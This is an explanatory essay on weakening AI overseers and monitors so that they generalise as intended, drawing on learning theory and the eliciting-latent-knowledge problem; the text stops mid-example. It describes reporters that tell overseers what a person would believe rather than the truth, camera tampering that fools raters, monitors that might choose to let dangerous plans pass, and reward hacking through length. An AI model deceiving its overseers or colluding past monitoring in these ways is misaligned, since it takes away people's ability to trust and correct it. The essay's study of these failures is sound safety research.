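# Limiting the capacity of AI overseers and monitors to improve how they generalise

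## What it means to limit an overseer, and why anyone would

In AI safety, an overseer is any model or person whose judgement trains, scores or checks another AI system. Examples include a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot replies and a model that marks another model's homework answers. Models now do much of this work, partly because people cannot read everything a popular system writes, and partly because some of it is too difficult for the people who would check it. But a model overseer learns from a limited set of labelled cases and then judges cases unlike them. One proposal for making it do so more reliably is to weaken it on purpose, by making it smaller, simpler or less informed. The hope is that a weakened overseer will learn the rule its trainers meant, because it cannot learn the more complicated rules that fit the same labels.

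A monitor is an overseer that watches a system in use and flags bad inputs, outputs or actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that flag prompts asking Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. A reward model is an overseer used during training. It learns from human preferences to score replies, perhaps giving 1.3 to one healthy grocery list and 0.4 to another, and developers then train a language model to produce replies that score higher.

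A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of a larger model, the numbers that model computes on its way to an answer. The larger model's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Many probes are used as monitors. For example, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which guards Anthropic's models against jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), has a linear probe as its first stage, followed by a heavier second stage.

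### Helpful, or just long?

Developers collect labels on tasks that are easy to label, but they also need judgements on tasks that are hard to label. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward model that learns from requests like writing a healthy grocery list, where anyone can check the response, and must then score attempts to "make sweeping advances in AI safety research". Whether it scores those attempts well depends on what it learned from the easy requests.

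Training data usually leave this open. A reward model trains on pairs of replies, with a mark for the one that a person preferred. In the standard set-up, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) lay out in *Helping or Herding?*, the model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts r until the preferred replies come out ahead. Nothing in the formula mentions helpfulness, and any r that puts the right reply on top will do.

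Suppose the trainers want r to measure how helpful a reply is. It might measure length instead, because people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. In the training set that *RRM* (2024) examines, the preferred reply is the longer one in around 60% of pairs. When the more helpful reply is also the longer one, the pair gives no evidence about whether r should measure helpfulness or length.

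Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 such pairs, all labelled correctly, and the preferred reply is longer in 600 of them and shorter in 400. A rule that always picks the longer reply gets 400 pairs wrong, so training pushes against it. A rule that picks the more helpful reply gets all 1,000 right, but so does one that picks the longer reply except in those 400 pairs, if the model has room to memorise them. These last two rules fit the training data equally well, but on a new pair where the shorter reply is better, the rule with memorised exceptions falls back on length and picks the wrong reply.

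In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem, which they call underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently once deployed. Testing on held-out pairs would expose the patched length rule, which has no stored exceptions for them, but not a rule based on a feature that nearly always accompanies helpfulness in the data.

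The gap matters more than usual for a reward model, because the language model that trains against it changes the inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues call this semi-adversarial, because training shifts the replies away from the ones people labelled and towards whatever the reward model overrates, such as padding if it measures length.

### Where developers can set a limit

Here, a learner's capacity means how many different labellings of its data it could fit. Ten cases with yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible labellings. A learner that could fit all of them would fit wrong labels as easily as right ones, so trainers learn very little from its success on those ten cases.

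People often measure a model's capacity by its number of parameters. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, warn that this may be a poor measure for non-linear models. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) uses a more practical measure called effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches an average training error of about zero. This depends on the whole procedure, including the training algorithm and any regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated solutions), so there are several ways to limit it.

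The bluntest way to limit an overseer is to use a smaller model. Eisenstein and colleagues, for instance, build reward models on versions of one language model with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The smallest has less room to store exceptions, but it also has less general knowledge, which an overseer may need to understand what it is judging.

Limiting only the trained part avoids some of that. A linear probe has one weight for each activation plus an offset, typically a few thousand numbers, while the model it reads from has billions. Training on the labels changes only the probe and leaves the model frozen. This makes "capacity" ambiguous, though. Clymer and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly draws out concepts a language model already has and teaches it few new ones. If so, how easily a probe learns a rule depends on what the frozen model already computes.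 A probe can learn helpfulness easily if the activations represent it plainly, and can learn "what a hurried rater would click" just as easily if they represent that.

Developers can also restrict the information that reaches an overseer of any size. A reward model given only the first hundred words of each reply cannot reward anything after them. A monitor might receive a record of an agent's actions but not the agent's explanation for them.

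A related method puts the restriction inside the model, as an information bottleneck. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, have the reward model squeeze each input into a compressed internal summary before scoring it. Write X for the input, Z for the summary and Y for the human preference. In its usual form, a bottleneck objective raises

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z),

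where I is mutual information, roughly how many bits one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how hard the squeeze is. Training rewards the summary for predicting the preference and charges it for everything it retains about the input. Miao and colleagues mean this to filter out features irrelevant to preference, and they name length bias among the spurious features that reward models pick up. There is a difficulty visible on paper. In data where the preferred reply is usually longer, length does help to predict the preference, and it takes very few bits to store. The objective by itself gives no reason to throw it out.

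The remaining option is to stop training early, which keeps the rules the model learned first and prevents it from learning the exceptions. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, has a similar purpose. Both help only if the model learns the intended rule early. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) suggests that length is one of the easy features for reward models to learn, so they may learn it before the intended rule.

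### The argument in three premises

The case for limiting an overseer can be written out like this:

1. The unintended rules that fit the training data need more capacity than the intended rule.
2. A limit set between the two rules out the unintended ones.
3. An overseer under that limit is still competent to judge the cases it will meet.

If all three hold, a limited overseer that fits its training data has learned the intended rule and can apply it elsewhere.

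Much of this reasoning is old. Jeffares and van der Schaar summarise the conventional view in statistical learning that a model should have enough capacity to capture the process that produced the data, but too little to memorise the labels. That view concerns new data from the same source. The argument for limiting overseers extends it to data from a different source, and this extension needs separate support.

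The most careful attempt to support premise 1 is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label the answers only in situations they understand. One possible reporter translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while another works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. The two give identical answers in every case that people could label correctly, but different answers when a thief fools the camera. Christiano and colleagues observe that the reporter that simulates a person has to contain an entire model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a mapping for each concept, so a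 penalty on complexity might favour the translator. They also construct cases where the simulator is the simpler of the two, so they offer the penalty only as a partial help.

Different evidence bears on different premises. Learning theory and thought experiments like the vault compare how much capacity different rules need, without training anything, so they bear on premise 1. Controlled experiments test premises 1 and 2 together. Researchers plant a shortcut or some false labels in the training data, vary the overseer's capacity, and check the overseer on cases where the planted rule and the intended rule disagree. Experiments on probes, reward models and small language models can test the same premises for rules that nobody planted, though it is then harder to tell which rule the overseer learned. Testing premise 3 requires hard, realistic cases, and deployed products supply many of them.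 A product's low error rate supports premise 3 but provides almost no evidence about premise 1, unless someone has also tried a larger overseer with the same training data.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish an overseer's competence from how well it generalises. Clymer and colleagues separate the two with a ratio they call elicitation, S/T. S is an overseer's accuracy on the new kind of case after training on the old kind, and T estimates the best accuracy it could reach if it also had training data of the new kind. If a large overseer scores 60% where it could have scored 80%, and a small one scores 57% where it could have scored 60%, their ratios are 0.75 and 0.95. The small overseer has carried over nearly all its ability, as premises 1 and 2 predict, but it is still the less accurate judge. The ratio is informative only alongside T, because an overseer that can only guess between two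 replies scores 50% out of a possible 50%, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.

### Memorised cases, shortcuts and copied errors

"Unintended rule" covers several failures, and premise 1 is much more plausible for some than for others.

Memorisation means fitting a training case in a way that depends on that case having been in the training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measure it by training the same reward model many times on different subsets of the data. The memorisation score for a pair of replies is the average probability the model gives to the correct choice when the pair was in training, minus the average when it was not. A pair at 0.95 with training and 0.55 without scores 0.40. A capacity limit ought to help most with memorisation, because each stored exception uses more capacity, while a general rule only has to be stored once.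 However, Verhoeven and colleagues think an ideal reward model would memorise some hard, contested comparisons to supplement its general rules, and a tight limit would prevent that too.

A shortcut is a simple feature that predicts the right label in training but fails to elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that appears to recognise cows but relies on the grass they stand on. With shortcuts, the reverse of premise 1 tends to hold. Counting words is far easier than telling whether an answer is helpful, so a limit on capacity could leave an overseer able to judge length but not helpfulness. In the 1,000 pairs above, a limit that removes the 400 stored exceptions leaves only the rule "long", unless the rule "helpful" also fits within the limit. Shortcuts and memorisation also occur together in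 practice. Verhoeven and colleagues report that reward models memorise the pairs that break the length rule.

A limit can instead target one particular shortcut, but someone has to know about the shortcut first. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons with images in which each shape always appeared in the same two corners, and the network learned to tell them apart by corner. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

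The third failure is copying the labellers' errors. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a person ever mislabels a case, a reporter that reproduces the mistake fits the data better than an honest one. A preference for simple rules that is only strong enough to break ties may then be too weak, because the limit has to outweigh the better fit. How hard that is depends on the errors. Random slips have no pattern, so an overseer can reproduce them only by memorising each one, and a limit should prevent that. Systematic errors can take little capacity to learn, as when labellers always trust a confident tone, or perhaps a lot, as when they believe whatever a well-staged video shows them.

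Each failure also takes a different test to detect. Testing on new cases from the same source as the training data exposes memorisation. A model that relies on shortcuts passes that test, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, and fails only on cases that differ systematically from the training data. Errors copied from the labels can go undetected in both tests if the same labellers mark the answers, and then only better labels will reveal them.

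### Too simple to go wrong, or too weak to plot

Some people favour small monitors for a different reason: they want a monitor that is too weak to plot. They worry that a monitor as capable as the system it watches might recognise a dangerous plan and choose to let it pass, which a much weaker model could not do skilfully. This is a reason to trust a small monitor even if it generalises worse than a large one, and it does not depend on premise 1.

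The two reasons also favour different designs. A linear probe on a very large model may satisfy someone worried about generalisation, since the trained part is tiny. It should be less reassuring to someone worried about plotting, because all the probe's inputs come from the model under suspicion. That person may prefer a separate small model that reads the text itself. Many developers choose small monitors for a third reason, to save money. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the cost, while a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed.

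## What learning theory says about capacity and memorisation

The result behind most arguments for simple models is a bound on how far a rule's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training cases. It starts from a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, in which every possible rule has a description of some length in bits. At most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, a scarcity that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, take as the heart of the matter. Suppose n labelled cases come independently from one source, and let δ be the risk of an unlucky sample that the trainers will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule describable in k bits satisfies

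test error − training error ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its true value. For a single rule chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is below its true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). With 2^k rules, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most the sum of the individual bounds, 2^k e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. Yang, Li and colleagues also give a sharper version for rules with no training errors, whose test error is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the two bounds are as follows.

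| Length of the rule | Largest gap between test and training error | Largest test error if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.69 |

A rule of 10,000 bits has one bit for every label, so it could simply store the labels, and the guarantee in the bottom row is no better than guessing.

This is weaker support for limiting an overseer than it looks, because the bound depends on the length of the rule that training returns, not the lengths of all the other rules the model could have learned. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that making the class of possible rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description, because 2^20 is about a million. For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 labels, that raises the bound from 0.187 to 0.188. So a large model whose training favours short rules gets almost the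 same guarantee as a small one. A hard limit matters mainly when nothing else in training keeps the rule short.

### How many labels can a linear probe memorise?

In the 1960s, Thomas Cover counted the ways a linear classifier can label a set of points, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces his argument. He added the training points one at a time. If a plane that produces a given labelling of the existing points can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the labelling of the existing points determines the new point's label. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double equals the number possible for the existing points in a space with one fewer dimension.

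Adding these up shows that the chance that a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit p random labels equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This chance is 1 when p is at most d, and exactly one half when p is 2d.

A probe on 4,096 activations has an even chance of fitting 8,192 random labels. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that this threshold is sharp in high dimensions. The same probe will almost certainly fit 7,400 random labels and almost certainly fail to fit 9,000. The threshold is more gradual in 15 dimensions, where a probe has an even chance of fitting 30 random labels and still has about a 5% chance of fitting 40.

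A linear probe is tiny next to the model it reads, but it may not be small relative to its training set. A probe on 4,096 activations could fit any labels for 4,000 training prompts, so a perfect training score would not be evidence that it generalises. If the activations are first reduced to 15 numbers, the probe can produce only about 2^151 different labellings of 10,000 cases, so 151 bits are enough to specify one. The probe on all 4,096 activations would need about 9,760 bits, nearly one per label.

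Cover assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, such as three points in a plane lying on one line. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) gives the example of data spread over a union of two subspaces, which breaks this assumption. Such alignments can only reduce the number of available labellings, so 2d is a generous estimate for real activations, which are unlikely to fill their space evenly.

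A model with the capacity to memorise does not necessarily use it, and accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), probes were trained on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. Probes of the same kind were also trained to predict tags assigned at random to each word type. On one layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. But transmitting the labels, including the bits needed for the probe itself, took 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones.

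They also measured this without encoding any weights. They trained the probe on a small portion of the data, used it to predict the next portion, counted the bits needed to correct its mistakes, then retrained it on all the data so far and repeated. A rule that the probe learns quickly needs fewer bits, so it counts as short. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) took such a total, subtracted the bits the final network still needed to encode the training labels, and treated the remainder as the length of the learned rule. Across 540 image classifiers, this length had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.08 for an estimate of how much information the weights held about the training data. This is encouraging for checking overseers for memorisation, though again only on test cases like the training cases.

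### Where the guarantee stops

Every number above depends on that condition because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, with the training cases as a sample of the rule's errors on the source that produced them. If the overseer is later given cases from a different source, the training cases are not a sample of its errors there, and neither a shorter rule nor more labels from the old source will fix this.

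Yang, Li and colleagues give an example in which a preference for short rules selects the wrong one. The task is to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training data contain every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings gets every training case right and can be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

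A similar split appeared in trained networks. Two small transformers learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, one reading the whole record of its working and the other only the current subproblem. On the longest records within the training range, both got 99.6% right. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the network that read everything fell to 24.5%, while the other stayed at 99.3%. Yet the bounds for ordinary test cases had differed by at most a constant factor.

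### Pricing a shortcut and its exceptions

An example with invented numbers illustrates what a capacity limit can and cannot do about shortcuts. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases. A shortcut such as "the longer reply is better" takes 20 bits to describe and fails on 50 of them. Memorising each exception takes another 10 bits, just enough to pick out one case in 1,000. The intended rule takes 300 bits to describe and gets every case right.

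The shortcut with all its exceptions takes 20 + 50 × 10 = 520 bits. With a limit of 300 to 519 bits, only the intended rule can fit all the data, so the limit forces the overseer to learn it. With a limit of 520 bits or more, both are possible, and the result depends on whether training favours the shorter rule. With a limit of 200 bits, the intended rule is too long. The overseer can at best learn the shortcut and memorise 18 exceptions, which leaves 32 training errors, and it behaves like the bare shortcut on new cases.

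Now suppose the data contain only 10 exceptions. The patched shortcut then takes 120 bits, fewer than the intended rule, so any limit loose enough to admit the intended rule also admits the shortcut. The two take the same number of bits at 28 exceptions. The first premise of the case for limiting an overseer is that unintended rules need more capacity than the intended one, and whether that is true depends partly on how many counterexamples the trainers have collected. Nobody knows in advance how many bits each rule takes, so finding the useful range of limits means testing on cases where the shortcut fails. Trainers who have such cases could add them to the training data instead, and each one would add 10 bits to the patched shortcut.

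Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the general version. They model a learner as choosing whichever rule has the lowest total of

bits to describe the rule + N × average extra bits per case,

where N is the number of training cases and the extra bits pay for whatever the rule predicts badly. The description is a fixed cost and the mistakes are a running cost, so more data favours rules that are longer but more accurate. In the illustration, the intended rule costs 280 bits more than the shortcut and saves half a bit per case, so it wins once there are more than 560 cases. If the shortcut fails on only 1% of cases, it takes 2,800.

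Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which networks had to sort by whether the number was above or below 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. As predicted, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit's shape when they had more data. The team also added watermarks that predicted the label better than the shape did, but a network could use them only by memorising many separate patterns. With enough data, networks switched from the shape to the watermarks. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations.

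The watermark result is the more useful one for overseers, because it resembles the case of a reward model that learns its labellers' habits. Suppose labellers make systematic errors on 5% of cases, and a model of the labellers that reproduces those errors takes 600 bits to describe. With 500 cases, the intended rule plus 25 memorised errors takes 550 bits, so it is the shorter description. With 1,000 cases it takes 800 bits, which is longer than the model of the labellers. A capacity limit below 600 bits would exclude the model of the labellers however much data was added, but would leave some training errors. Theory favours a limit most clearly in this situation, where the intended rule is simpler than its rival but the rival fits the data better.

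The number of bits needed to encode a rule depends on both the rule and the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number needed for complicated rules, because the model has already absorbed some of the structure they need. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only a network's activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each unit, shifted its preference between an easy feature and a harder one. So a developer who swaps a large pretrained overseer for a small one may lower the capacity limit while increasing the number of bits the intended rule needs. If "helpful" takes 300 bits in the large model and 700 in the small one, the swap could rule out the rule it was meant to protect.

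### Bottlenecks and changing environments

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) states the information bottleneck objective in its original form, due to Tishby and colleagues, as minimising

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

As in the earlier form, training reduces the information the summary Z keeps about the input X and increases the information it carries about the label Y. Here β weights the second term, so a larger β allows Z to keep more information about X. When Z is a fixed function of X, the first term is the entropy of Z, the average number of bits needed to record it.

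*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows when an information bottleneck, which limits how much information a model's summary of its input can keep, helps the model generalise. In one example, the label equals an intended yes-or-no feature, and a spurious feature agrees with it most of the time, say 90%. A summary that keeps both features takes about 1.47 bits, while one that keeps only the intended feature takes 1 bit and makes no errors. The bottleneck drops the spurious feature because it is redundant once the intended feature is known.

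Their next example reverses this. The label depends on two intended features together, with some noise, and a single spurious feature predicts the noisy label better than both combined. Keeping the intended features takes 2 bits, while keeping the spurious one takes 1. A bottleneck now excludes the intended features, as a tight limit did in the 1,000 cases.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, invariance. They train on data from several environments and accept only summaries for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A spurious feature whose reliability varies between environments fails this test. Among the accurate summaries that pass, their method takes the one with the lowest entropy. They prove that this combination generalises to new environments under certain conditions, including that the intended features take only values seen in training. They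 also prove that without this condition no method can guarantee success on the linear classification problems they study, because several dividing planes fit the training data equally well and disagree only outside it.

The experimental results are less clear-cut than the theorems. On a test of the redundant kind with three environments, the error rate was 42% with ordinary training, 45% with invariance alone, and zero with the bottleneck, whether or not invariance was added. With six environments, the error rate was 2% with the bottleneck alone but 43% with the bottleneck and invariance together.

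Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, then found cases where the combination fails even in theory. In one, a spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other, and its sign predicts the label as well as the intended feature does. The spurious feature passes the invariance test, and the method selects it because it never varies within an environment and so has zero entropy there. In a new environment, the resulting classifier does no better than chance. Deng and Jia's remedy requires counterfactual supervision, in which the learner is told what the label would have been if part of the input had been different. This supervision provides information about the intended rule that compression could not.

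A bottleneck can also still allow memorisation. A large network could memorise every training label and pass on only the remembered answer, as a one-bit summary. Yang, Shi and colleagues discuss a published example and show how adding a term that penalises the network producing the summary solves this problem. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that networks can generalise well with no clear sign of compression and can compress while generalising badly. The case for a bottlenecked reward model like that of Miao and colleagues therefore has to rest on experiments.

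### What a limit can cost

Test error in large neural networks often follows a pattern called double descent. As the model grows, test error falls, rises once the model has room to fit noise, then falls again past the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, sometimes to below its earlier minimum. The older view included only the first fall and the rise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, cite many studies in which growth beyond the size needed to fit the training data reduces average test error.

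Linear regression shows how this can happen. With as many weights as training points, there is usually exactly one solution that fits every point, and it has to bend sharply to pass through the noise. With more weights there are infinitely many, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be smoother. So shrinking a very large overseer a little could make it worse, by moving it towards the size where it can only just fit its data. This does not contradict the description-length bound, since a rule with many parameters can still have a short description. But a larger overseer with lower average error could still do worse on rare cases. Sagawa and colleagues also argue that large models tend towards solutions that memorise fewer examples, and in their image experiments larger models did worse on the rare groups where a shortcut failed.

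Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, objects more directly that some memorising is necessary. Real categories consist of many kinds of case, a few common and most rare. In a training set of n cases, many kinds will appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that the overseer will probably never meet another, so storing the example gains nothing. Others each make up around 1/n of all cases, and the overseer has only the stored example to go on when it meets another. The overseer can't tell these two groups apart from one case of each kind, so it has to store them all to do well on the useful ones.

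Feldman quantifies this for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training cases, about 17% of the cases are the only one of their kind. In a task with ten equally common classes and a best possible error rate of about 15%, a learner that fails to fit these cases loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman also cites experimental evidence from differentially private training, which limits how much a model can depend on any single example. In one study, it cut accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, but accuracy on the more uniform MNIST digits fell only from 99.2% to 98%.

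The argument depends on fairly clean labels. When the data contain many similar cases, the learner can infer a case's label from them, and memorising a wrong label does harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) makes the same point about high noise rates and questions how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) instead extends Feldman's argument, claiming that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

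For a monitor, the rare kinds of case may be the ones that matter. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a rule which saves Δ bits per case on a fraction π of cases improves the average over all cases by only π × Δ bits. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, missing every attack adds 0.001 to a monitor's error rate, which is far too little to show up in any bound in the table above. And if the training data contain only one example of some method of attack, a capacity limit tight enough to make the monitor ignore mislabelled cases may make it ignore that example too.

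## Whether honest reporting is the cheaper thing to learn

In one of the illustrations above, the intended rule took 300 bits to describe and a model of the labellers took 600, so a capacity limit between the two favoured the intended rule. If the sizes were reversed, the limit would favour the model of the labellers. Christiano and colleagues tried to work out which description to expect to be shorter when an AI system knows more than the people who train it.

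In the example of the diamond in the vault, the AI system considers many possible sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences stop a thief. Others let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The videos look the same, so the ratings don't favour stopping the thief.

But the predictor could hardly forecast that video without inferring that something is blocking the camera. This knowledge is latent, meaning that it is in the predictor's calculations but not in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report it.

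### Two reporters with the same training score

The reporter takes the predictor's calculations as input, so a probe on a language model's activations is a very small reporter. Developers might get training cases that people can label correctly by letting a weak AI system run the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious on video.

Christiano and colleagues define the two rival reporters for a simplified case in which both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag".

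The direct translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports its location. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what someone who saw them would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a broader failure, in which the reporter learns to reason for itself instead of reading the predictor. The reporter learns this reasoning from questions people can answer, so it does not extend to harder ones. An overseer could fail in this way without simulating a human.

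Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate a human viewer, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault and tampers with the camera in ways that would fool other people. The operator knows what happened and can label these cases correctly, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer makes mistakes in training. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough viewer, who checks for every software vulnerability the operator might have thought of. This reporter fits all the new labels and still misses an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

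Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the reporter itself that training could penalise. Training would minimise

question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. They assume for this purpose that the labels contain no errors. Both reporters then have the same loss, and training selects whichever has the lower penalty.

### Penalising complexity

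A complexity penalty, such as weight decay or early stopping, might favour the translator because only the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers could widen this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question. The translator would then need to map only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of its model of people.

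The counterexample depends on how the two reporters grow as the predictor gets larger. The simulator's size depends on the human model, which stays the same. The translator has to connect human concepts to whatever the predictor uses. If the predictor models the world as solid objects, counting the people in a room is easy. If it models molecules, atoms or fields, each additional layer between these and human concepts makes the translation longer, until eventually the simulator is the simpler reporter.

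They make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly.

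As an example with invented numbers, suppose people recognise ten kinds of object. In a world where each kind covers 100 cells, the patterns take about 1,000 bits to store, and in a world where each covers 10,000 cells, they take about 100,000. Suppose the rules of behaviour take 5,000 bits in the first world and 20,000 in the second. A complexity penalty then selects the translator in the first world and the simulator in the second.

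Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example is not very realistic, and that the layers can't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation could already be complicated for existing neural networks, whose workings people mostly can't read.

Later arguments about ELK have focused on whether the translator can grow without limit. At worst, a reporter could contain a copy of the entire predictor, plus a part of fixed size for expressing things in human terms. That would limit how complex the reporter must be to report what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor records only the positions of the diamond and the walls, the reporter still has to work out whether the diamond is inside them, and other questions could need far more reasoning. The complexity is therefore limited for any fixed list of questions, but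 not for all the questions people might ask. This is good news for a monitor that only has to answer one question, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera, but it doesn't show that the translator is simpler than the simulator.

Two proposals try to save the complexity penalty. One uses the fact that a translator fits only one predictor. For example, a translator might report a diamond when the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a rule that would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A simulator needs only the video, so it would work with many predictors, and training could penalise it for that. Christiano and colleagues justify this proposal as a form of compression, because a translator carries information about its predictor, so a joint description of the two could be short. Their counterexample is a simulator that checks whether it has the expected predictor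 and answers nonsense if not. This check has a short description when the predictor does, as might be true of a model with billions of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

The other proposal is to grow the predictor in small steps and penalise only the change in the reporter at each step. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original ELK report, discusses it in *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 submitted proposals. For a simple enough predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer. Later updates might then preserve it, because switching to a simulator would require adding a whole model of people at once. This fails if the predictor acquires a fundamentally different way of predicting, such as reasoning about moving objects instead of single cells. The translator then needs a whole new section, and a simulator could fill that gap with a smaller change to the reporter.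 The reporter would then probably answer honestly about some of what the predictor knows and simulate people for the rest.

### Penalising computation

Penalising computation time is different from penalising program length, because a short program can take a long time to run. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through the human model and find the best explanation of the video, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed.

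This penalty may also favour the translator when the predictor is very large. If the predictor's net has 10^13 variables, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer a question, but the simulator's running time could also grow, even though its size stays fixed. Finding the best explanation of some evidence can be extremely hard, and a simulator searching for it could always use more time. The translator reuses the predictor's own version of this work, and the time saved may grow as the predictor grows.

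However, the training cases may be too easy for this to matter. If a modest amount of reasoning is enough to match the labels, the simulator's running time stays fixed as the predictor grows, and translation becomes slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. Adding impossibly hard cases doesn't help. If the answer depends on a message nobody can decrypt, the predictor can't decrypt it either, so the translator gains no advantage. The training set would need cases that are hard to work out from the video but easy for a reporter that knows what happened.

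Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty than about the one on complexity. They could not rule out that someone might construct such a training set, and they wrote that the counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They would also accept it if the fastest reporter only used honest translation as one step in its calculation, since developers might be able to extract that step.

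Checking the simulator's answers across many cases can make its job harder. Suppose that repeatedly reading a certain part of the computer's memory looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. When these reads occur, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond 1%. People can see the reads but don't understand them, so they give tampering and a successful defence a probability of 1% each.

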